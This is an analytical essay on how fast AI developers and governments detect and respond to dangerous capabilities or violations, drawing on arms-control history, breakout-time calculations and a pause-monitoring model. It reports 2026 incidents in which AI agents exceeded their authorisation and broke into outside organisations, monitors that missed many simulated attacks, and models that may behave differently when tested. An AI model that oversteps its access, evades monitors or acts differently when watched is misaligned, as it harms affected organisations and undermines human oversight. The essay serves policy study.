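In response to the August finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also set up a system to monitor Astra's written reasoning, which could trigger a security review or interrupt risky activity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*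 that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with the affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. When OpenAI released Astra, it limited access to Astra's strongest hacking tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could also mistakenly block legitimate tasks.

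OpenAI responded quickly by the standards of arms control, starting 25 days before its firm finding. Acting on "cannot rule out" gave it a small buffer, much as Karnofsky had recommended. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the new urgency to an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without that incident, the warning about Astra might have led to a smaller slowdown.

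OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after the first warning. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework while making decisions under it. OpenAI says the new rules will be stricter. But OpenAI had six months' notice from the High rating, and it would have been better to settle the safeguards for Critical during that time.

The tripwire also fired too late to prevent the capability. OpenAI had already built Astra by the time its testers concluded that the model might be able to break into many well-protected systems. If the aim was to prevent anyone from creating such a model, B had already run out.

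There was still time to prevent outsiders from misusing Astra, because OpenAI controlled the weights and could decide who used the model and for what. This control is valuable, but it depends on good security and does little to protect a company from a model's actions while staff are training and testing the model. OpenAI's description of the Critical level includes the danger of attacks on its infrastructure.

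### Why biological thresholds are harder to judge

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one covers new weapons that could be as harmful as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead.

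In May 2025 Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which mainly addresses weapons misuse by people with modest resources. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the policy's rewrite, reports that the company's models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly. Anthropic can therefore no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that newer models are available before they end.

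OpenAI's question about hacking took less than a month to resolve, probably in part because testers can give a model a realistic copy of a protected computer system and see whether it breaks in. A convincing biology test needs people working in a laboratory for months, and it cannot include the final step. If such a study takes eight months and abilities double every four months, the newest models will be about four times as capable as the one studied by the time the results arrive.

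The most informative tests of biological risk may therefore take longer than any practical safety margin allows. A developer would then have to add safeguards before it is sure it needs them, as Anthropic did. This is a reasonable way to protect its own models, but it does little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, but found that it was too uncertain to make a strong case.

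A clear finding at the higher threshold might not change much either. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of requests, and to recommend policies to governments. The policy only recommends, for the whole industry, security strong enough to stop very capable attackers.

### Who decides when a model has crossed the line

Even a good test can underestimate a model if testers do not elicit its best performance. A developer has to try different prompts, extra training and better tools, because users or thieves may discover these methods later. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.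 The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. If testing methods understate a model's ability by a third, the developer has to multiply its safety margin by 1.5, which turns a margin of 2.8 into 4.2. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

For some thresholds, the result depends mostly on judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

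Either of two conditions meets the current version of the higher threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or seems likely to, plausibly because of automated research. A company that waited to observe the doubling would be warned only after the acceleration had begun. Anthropic accepts that the threshold has been hard to define and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

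Companies sometimes change a threshold for reasons other than avoiding it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using models' ability to copy themselves and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the level it first chose did not require them. By contrast, the forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise that someone might have written in 2020, to pause if AI seemed to be deceiving people, and argues that companies should pause now because models have already done this or come close. Companies never made that promise, and people in 2020 might have put the thresholds in the wrong places. Still, outsiders gain little assurance from a threshold that a company can raise as soon as its models get near it.

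Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". Its chief executive and one other senior official make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or if a model is highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

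### How to get an earlier warning

The simplest remedy is a wider margin. If abilities double every four months, a fivefold margin gives just over nine months between the alarm and the danger. But the alarm would also go off for many models that were still harmless, and each false alarm would cost the developer money and delay its work. A developer under pressure from competitors would be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the next alarm.

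Forecasts can warn a developer before it has trained the dangerous model. OpenAI's first framework required it to strengthen its security if it reached the High level or forecast that it would. Altman's announcement in January was a short-range forecast. A longer-range one could let a company start building safeguards for the next level while its models were still safe. But forecasts can be badly wrong, especially about sudden jumps in capability, so developers would still need to test.

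Tests during training could detect a jump sooner. Developers could test a saved copy of the model every two weeks. At the four-month rate, abilities would grow by only about 9 per cent between tests, and developers could stop the run before the model reached the dangerous level. However, a partly trained model may perform worse than it will after further training and with better tools, so the threshold would have to allow for those gains. Only quick tests would fit this schedule, so testing during training would help more with hacking than with biology.

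Even with these changes, a developer would still judge its own results. Embedded evaluators could help address this. They work for an outside organisation but sit in the developer's offices, with continuing access to unreleased models and test results. By contrast, an external reviewer under Anthropic's policy receives a written Risk Report within a week of the company's board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. An embedded evaluator could see a worrying result the day it came in and check whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the model's best performance.

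Outside evaluators who share an office with the people they are checking would find it hard to stay independent. They may come to sympathise with the staff, and the company could withdraw their access. Anthropic already bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and wants them to come from organisations whose survival does not depend on AI companies. It says no well-established organisations do this work yet. Evaluators who can only advise may shorten D, but the company still decides whether to stop training.

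## How long does it take to notice a violation and act on it?

An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous result still depends on somebody else to act on it. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought arms control had the same weakness. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He took the argument to a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when Washington was mostly debating whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test. He wrote that a government planning to cheat would study how to escape the penalty as well as detection.

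*Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) describes what Iklé expected from four kinds of response to a violation. He expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly and condemnation rarely changes the military balance. He thought political and economic sanctions would have more effect, but mainly on cautious governments, and he doubted they could work without military measures to back them.

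Iklé called a military response "restorative" if it put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming tests it had given up. A violator that expects only this response risks almost nothing, because it gets ahead if nobody notices the cheating and is no worse off than without the agreement if somebody does. Iklé described this bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Even a 90 per cent chance of detection might not deter a government that saw it this way. He therefore thought the injured country had to go further and treat the violation as evidence of hostile intent, building up its forces until the violator regretted having cheated.

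Democracies find it hard to make that threat convincing. Their citizens have to accept what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms race. They also have to believe the accusation, so the government needs evidence that looks authoritative and impartial. And officials may care more about their other plans for relations with the violator, such as a further treaty, than about a violation they can no longer prevent.

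Roberts adds a difficulty that Iklé, writing mainly about the two superpowers, did not emphasise. Many later treaties have dozens of members, and most violations threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states, for instance, showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments reluctant to impose penalties can also dispute the evidence. This became easier after the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic "Yellow Rain" in Asia and failed to convince many friendly governments.

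### Four violations and their delays

The table lists the detection delay, D, and the response delay, R, in four well-known cases. Here, R ends with the first major response that took effect, even if it did not last or did not solve the problem.

| Violation | Breach | Firm finding | Response | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | October 1989 | April 1992: Russia bans the programme | 14½ years | 2½ years |
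| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | February 1985 | September 1989: Moscow agrees to destroy it | 2–4 years | 4½ years |
| North Korea's plutonium | May 1992 | February 1993 | October 1994: a freeze, which lasts until 2002 | 9 months | 20 months |
| Russia's INF missile | 2008 | Late 2011 | August 2019: the United States leaves the treaty | About 3½ years | Nearly 8 years |

The split between D and R depends on what counts as a firm finding. An anthrax outbreak in 1979 gave the first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme. If that sign counted as a firm finding, D would fall to 4 years and R would rise to 13, but their total would still be 17.

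**Soviet biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped write it but was already expanding a secret network of laboratories and factories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised the outbreak the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments could not convincingly rebut this explanation until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the network's institutes, defected to Britain.

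President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and banned it that April. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but the visits ended within a few years and never included its main military laboratories. The 2½ years in the table are therefore the time it took to get a promise. The Soviet Union had biological weapons before the treaty began, so B was effectively zero and faster detection could not have prevented the capability.

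**The Krasnoyarsk radar.** The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because radars in the interior could help guide such a defence. A country could stockpile interceptors in secret and deploy them quickly, but a large radar took five to seven years to build and could not be hidden from satellites. Radar construction therefore gave the other country more warning of a banned defence than any other part of the system did.

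American intelligence took a year or more to notice a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to Koch and colleagues, even though its receiver building was about 80 metres tall and 150 metres long. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, in a region that analysts had no reason to search. Satellites could miss a large undeclared data centre for the same reason. The United States had once asked for advance notice of any such radar, which would have cut the detection time D to zero, but the Soviet Union refused.

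Analysts found the radar in July 1983. In January 1984 the Reagan administration said it was "almost certainly" a violation, and it dropped the qualification in February 1985. Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, though it was badly placed for that. The United States insisted that only complete dismantlement would do, while continuing to observe the treaty and to negotiate others. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy the radar in September 1989. (Russia later asked to turn what was left of the buildings into a furniture factory, and Washington consented.)

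Koch and colleagues count this as the only success among their four cases, and the radar never went into service. But seven to nine years passed between the start of construction and the agreement to destroy it, so a more stubborn government would have had time to finish. In line with Iklé's prediction, they also conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet leaders, who expected the American response to be tolerable.

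Inspectors worked fastest in North Korea, which joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept IAEA inspections until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The inspectors' samples suggested several batches, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty.

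Under the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of new power reactors. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, gave sanctions part of the credit. The freeze held for eight years, but about 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in the country, sealed in canisters and under inspection. The deal left their removal to a later stage, which never came.

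The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and extracted plutonium from the rods. It tested a bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the IAEA's demand. It then received further concessions, walked out of talks in April 2009 and tested again a month later. D was shorter than in the other three cases, and there was ample time to respond. If the rods had left the country in the 1990s, North Korea would have had to run its reactor for years to replace them.

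**Russia's missile.** Most of these dates come from a New York Times report discussed at a July 2014 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee (*Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, 2015). According to the report, Russia began violating the treaty in 2008, and the Obama administration concluded in late 2011 that a violation was likely. The administration did not brief its NATO allies until January 2014, although the banned missiles could reach them and not the United States. In the meantime, Congress received two compliance reports that did not mention the problem.

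Stephen Rademaker, a former Assistant Secretary of State for Arms Control, called the delay in briefing allies a mystery. He guessed that the violation was inconvenient for an administration hoping for further arms control, though he acknowledged that the administration might reject this description. Half a century earlier, Iklé had described the same temptation to delay.

The administration publicly accused Russia at the end of July 2014, but it had few good responses. Steven Pifer, a former ambassador, told the committee that leaving the treaty would free Russia to deploy the missiles while the United States, having destroyed its own under the treaty, had none to match them. The Pentagon had no plans for new ones, and he thought allies were very unlikely to accept them on their territory. Jim Thomas, a defence analyst, wanted to start designing missiles and consulting possible hosts at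 once, so that the United States could deploy them quickly if it decided to. By early 2017 Russia had deployed the missile. When the United States withdrew from the treaty two years later, it regained the freedom to build similar missiles, but Russia still had its own.

In this case, detection came more than five years before deployment. Dismantling had also made the compliant side slower to respond, because it had to start again from the design stage. Thomas's proposal would have shortened R without breaking the treaty, but it would have cost money and worried the allies whose support Pifer wanted.

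R was longer than D in the two missile-related cases and in North Korea. But all four cases are notorious, and the delays would be much shorter in quieter disputes that officials settled by consultation.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI systems exceeded their authorisation and reached external organisations. These incidents give some idea of how long developers and governments take to learn about a problem, although they were not treaty violations, since no treaty covers them.

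| Incident | When it happened | Later date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI attributes it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Government told on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April | Anthropic discloses them on 30 July | 3–4 months |
| Google's breach | May | Google confirms it in September | 3–5 months |

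The intervals measure different things. The Hugging Face interval is closest to D as defined for arms control, because it ends when the developer learned who was responsible. The Australian interval ends when the government heard about it, so it may include weeks in which somebody else already knew. The intervals for Anthropic and Google end with public statements, which can come well after an internal finding.

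All four intervals are much shorter than the Krasnoyarsk or INF delays, but the events were shorter too. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended. That was too late to interrupt the attack, though the finding could help prevent the next one.

### How quickly developers must report

California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious incidents:

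| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
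| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | The developer learns that its model was involved | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

New York's deadline is the strictest for an ordinary incident. The EU code distinguishes more precisely between kinds of harm, but signing it is voluntary for developers.

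These deadlines all start when the developer finds out, so none of them limits the time before that. A company that told the Australian government on 10 September would have met a 72-hour deadline if it had confirmed the incident on 7 September, and a 15-day deadline if it had discovered it on 26 August. In either case, the government would have waited 84 days. A developer that monitors its systems poorly gets more time, which is the wrong incentive. A deadline for reviewing logs would shorten D more than a tighter reporting deadline.

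Most of the events on California's list of reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that hurt nobody might fall outside it. The reports go to authorities in California, New York and the EU, who might not tell a foreign government whose systems were affected.

### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI has tried to shorten its response time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI monitors its agents' written reasoning, and that when this monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For severe cases, OpenAI wants a shutdown that requires no human decision.

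Under OpenAI's half-hour rule, the agents stop if staff cannot decide what to do in time. This keeps R close to 30 minutes but causes some unnecessary interruptions. In the INF case, officials took years to settle on a response, and the missile programme continued in the meantime. OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, half an hour would have been more than enough time to respond. But the company had already studied that incident when it made this claim, and the next one may be different.

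The rule also depends on the monitor raising an alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. The other 12 must have triggered an alarm in between one and nine of their ten trials, so the average chance of catching an attack in a single trial was somewhere between

$$\frac{8 + 12 \times 0.1}{40} = 23\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{8 + 12 \times 0.9}{40} = 47\%.$$

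Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the rate for ordinary misbehaviour could be higher or lower. METR, a research nonprofit, then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

An advanced system may be running on many machines, so stopping it can also take more than switching one off. A commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach other services. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. It acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need to be harder to circumvent and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate.

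### Sanctions and resumed racing

A company can stop its own agents because it wants them stopped. A government that is secretly breaking an AI agreement doesn't want to stop, so other governments would have to penalize it.

Sanctions on chips are an obvious choice because so few companies make the most advanced ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This would mainly slow the violator's next data centre. A violator that already had enough chips could continue its training run, just as Iran continued to enrich uranium under sanctions with the centrifuges it had. Chip sanctions would work better against a violator that still needed more chips, and whether it did would depend on how much compute the agreement had let it keep.

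The compliant states could instead abandon the agreement and resume their own training. This is Iklé's restorative response, and as in the earlier rearmament example, the violator would keep its head start. Racing to catch up can restore the balance if governments banned a capability because one side might gain an advantage from it, but if they banned an AI capability because nobody could control it, racing also brings the danger closer. The threat to resume training might still deter a government that cared mostly about being ahead, but carrying it out would defeat the purpose of such a ban.

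### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a more forceful response. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate every other state, and that a state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone else. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think large data centres are too exposed to protect fully. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction.

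In their escalation ladder, states begin with espionage, then covertly disrupt the project, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and only then consider physical strikes or threats to things unrelated to AI. The authors want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend putting large data centres far from cities and agreeing not to build them in fortified bunkers. They compare this to the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

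The activity they most want to deter is fully automated AI research. If it made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A nine-month delay in responding, which is how long the IAEA needed to reach a finding on North Korea, would then allow seven and a half years of progress at the ordinary rate.

Deterrence of this kind requires states to know what their rivals are doing, and Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they can know enough. States can see chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it seemed to need so little computing power. Development is also spread over many laboratories and sites, and a sudden advance could be over before anyone understood it. Spies sent to judge a rival's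 progress might also steal its methods, which would give the rival another reason to hide its work.

Arnold worries that a state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack without cause, or might miss a real breakthrough. Since missing one could be fatal, each side would lean towards attacking early and would know that the other was thinking the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor visibility would tempt frightened states to strike early, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make this less likely. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections, which could show that their data centres were doing harmless work. Some critics expect automated research to reach superintelligence within days or weeks, but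 Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. If those projections proved wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit with a wider margin.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the instability, but it does less to show that sabotage would come in time. If automated research took two years to produce a decisive advantage, a rival whose spies noticed within six months would have plenty of time to disrupt it. If it took three weeks, only a state already watching from inside the project could respond. Inspections would reduce the uncertainty, but the proposal has to work in some form before states agree to them, and until then it relies on espionage.

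Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from critics at RAND. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it from trying. Iklé made the same complaint about restorative measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They also expect the attacks to become more severe if it persisted, so it could end up worse off than if it had stopped.

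They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But the strikes on Iran also ended inspections there, and a state whose first data centre had been sabotaged would likewise have good reason to hide its second, even if it had built the first in the open.

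## How fast must detection be?

A state that hid a data centre from its rivals would still need time to train a model in it. Anyone who knows the size of the training run and the number of chips can estimate this breakout time:

$$B = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{useful operations per chip per second}}.$$

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the earlier accounting example, 100,000 of them would finish a run of that size in about 145 days. A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellite searches find reliably, would need about four years.

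If governments needed four months to respond, inspectors would have about three weeks to detect a run at the larger site and more than three and a half years at the smaller one.

The calculation assumes that the chips run day and night, that fast connections let them work as one machine, and that the run succeeds on the first attempt. Breakdowns and failed experiments would add to B. But a state that started from a stolen or open-weight model could skip most of the work.

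Known sites could complete a forbidden run much faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. The largest had about 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in 48 days. If the trend has continued, the largest now has about 1.8 million and would need eight days. Inspectors inside the building might notice a forbidden run within hours, which would leave governments about a week to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point, but an operator breaking the rules on its government's orders would have no reason to.

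A strict limit on the size of training runs gives inspectors even less time. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets its limits in operations and relies on chip tracking to verify them. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the strictest in existing proposals, in 29 days. Reaching that limit would not by itself give the state a dangerous model, since large developers already do runs of that size routinely. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates that the largest site could repeat the training of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month.

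### Why the same chips become more dangerous

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations. To measure this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match an older model's estimated capability but needed less compute to train. If the compute required falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the breakout time after $t$ years is

$$B(t) = \frac{B_0}{g^{\,t}}.$$

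At a threefold gain per year, the requirement falls ninefold in two years. With the same 10,000 chips, the site would then need 161 days instead of four years.

Estimates of $g$ vary. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an influential study by Ho and colleagues found a gain of 22,000 times over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. The 2025 paper's own estimate for the same period is about 3,360 times, or 2.25 times a year. The last row of the table uses a hypothetical faster rate to show how sensitive the result is to $g$.

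| Gain per year | Time needed by 10,000 chips, two years later |
|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 285 days |
| 2.7 times | 196 days |
| 3 times | 161 days |
| 5 times | 58 days |

Progress has been less steady than these averages imply. In the same paper's analysis, 72 per cent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older design, which reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more data. The time a hidden site needs might therefore stay at four years for a long while, then fall to months after a single discovery. The gains also depend on scale. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's progress may have been only about 20-fold, but such runs are 100 million times smaller than the strictest treaty limit.

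Meanwhile, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and could be roughly 3,000 times today's by 2030 if the trend continues. If governments froze development in 2030, a violator would have a much larger run to repeat, so a site of a given size would take longer. After the freeze, the largest runs would stop growing but efficiency would keep improving, so B would shrink again.

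Nobody would actually start a four-year run. When Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible training time, it allows for the fact that a developer who waits can use better methods and chips. For a hidden site that cannot get new chips, only the methods improve. A state that waits $t$ years before training finishes after

$$t + \frac{B_0}{g^{\,t}} \text{ years}.$$

With a threefold yearly gain and a B₀ of four years, the state finishes soonest if it waits 16 months and then trains for 11. This takes 27 months in total, compared with 48 if it started training immediately.

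The rule determines how much of those 27 months inspectors can use. If an agreement bans only large training runs, the state does not violate it while it waits, and B is 11 months. If the agreement requires states to declare every chip, the breach begins when the state hides them, and inspectors have the full 27 months. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants' rule on uranium mines would have given inspectors more time in the same way.

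### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long pause is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. *AI 2040* calls its proposal Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan has six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and aims to slow research, make AI laboratories more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries.

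In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Instead, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Research is open so each side can see what the other is working on.

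A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate that a competent hidden Chinese project, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate, before allowing for later detection, is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A site of that size could repeat Grok 4's training run in under ten days, although by 2029 the frontier will probably have moved far beyond Grok 4.

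Plan A lets compute grow but tightly limits improvements in algorithms, because a hidden project can copy a better algorithm but not chips. This fits the calculation above, where only better methods made the hidden site faster.

It also means that huge numbers of chips accumulate in declared data centres. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls them "dry tinder", because a government that abandoned the agreement could quickly use them for research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that spare compute could lead to very rapid development if an agreement collapsed, and says this is why Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

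### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan tests whether a pause like this could last. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower. If the leader stops, the follower continues to advance through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's models and methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the gap is $G$, the follower's own research closes $a$ of it per month, and diffusion closes a share $\delta$, the follower catches up after

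$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right) \text{ months}.$$

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, which in his model imply that diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

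If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but each keeps installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year, since four times the compute only doubles the pace of research. A follower that waits before cheating therefore starts with more compute and catches up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause to 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two.

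The response window, $w$, is the catch-up time $B$ minus the response delay $R$. The main example sets $R$ to zero, so the window equals the catch-up time. A system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even if everyone had complied in the meantime.

Monitoring produces findings at random times, at an average rate of $m$ per month if there is a violation to find. The chance of at least one finding within the window is

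$$1-e^{-mw}.$$

Whether that chance is high enough to deter cheating depends on what each government stands to gain or lose. Gan gives the possible outcomes these values:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the other country does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other country advances | 0.6 |

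The values combine the chance of surviving, the benefit of controlling the technology and the cost of developing it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. If monitoring catches the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}), \qquad\text{which means}\qquad m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

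At the start, with a window of 12 months, the countries need 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. The required rate rises as the window shrinks.

The countries must also prefer a monitored pause to racing. Before monitoring is counted, pausing is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and each unit of $m$ reduces that advantage by 27. They will therefore accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. In the example, the window falls below this length after 18.9 months.

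| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement's end date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, close to the end of the example's 36-month pause. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

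A slow response also makes the last workable date earlier. The date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and to month 10.9 if the leader needs two. A delay of just over five months would rule out the agreement from the start. In the four arms control cases described earlier, the shortest response took 20 months. Restarting a paused programme should be much quicker than negotiating with North Korea, but governments would still have to agree that the finding was real.

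If compute doubled every six months during Plan A's five-year pause, it would grow about a thousandfold, and by the same equations the window would be little more than a month at the end. Deterring a breakout would then take about six times as much monitoring as the two countries would pay for.

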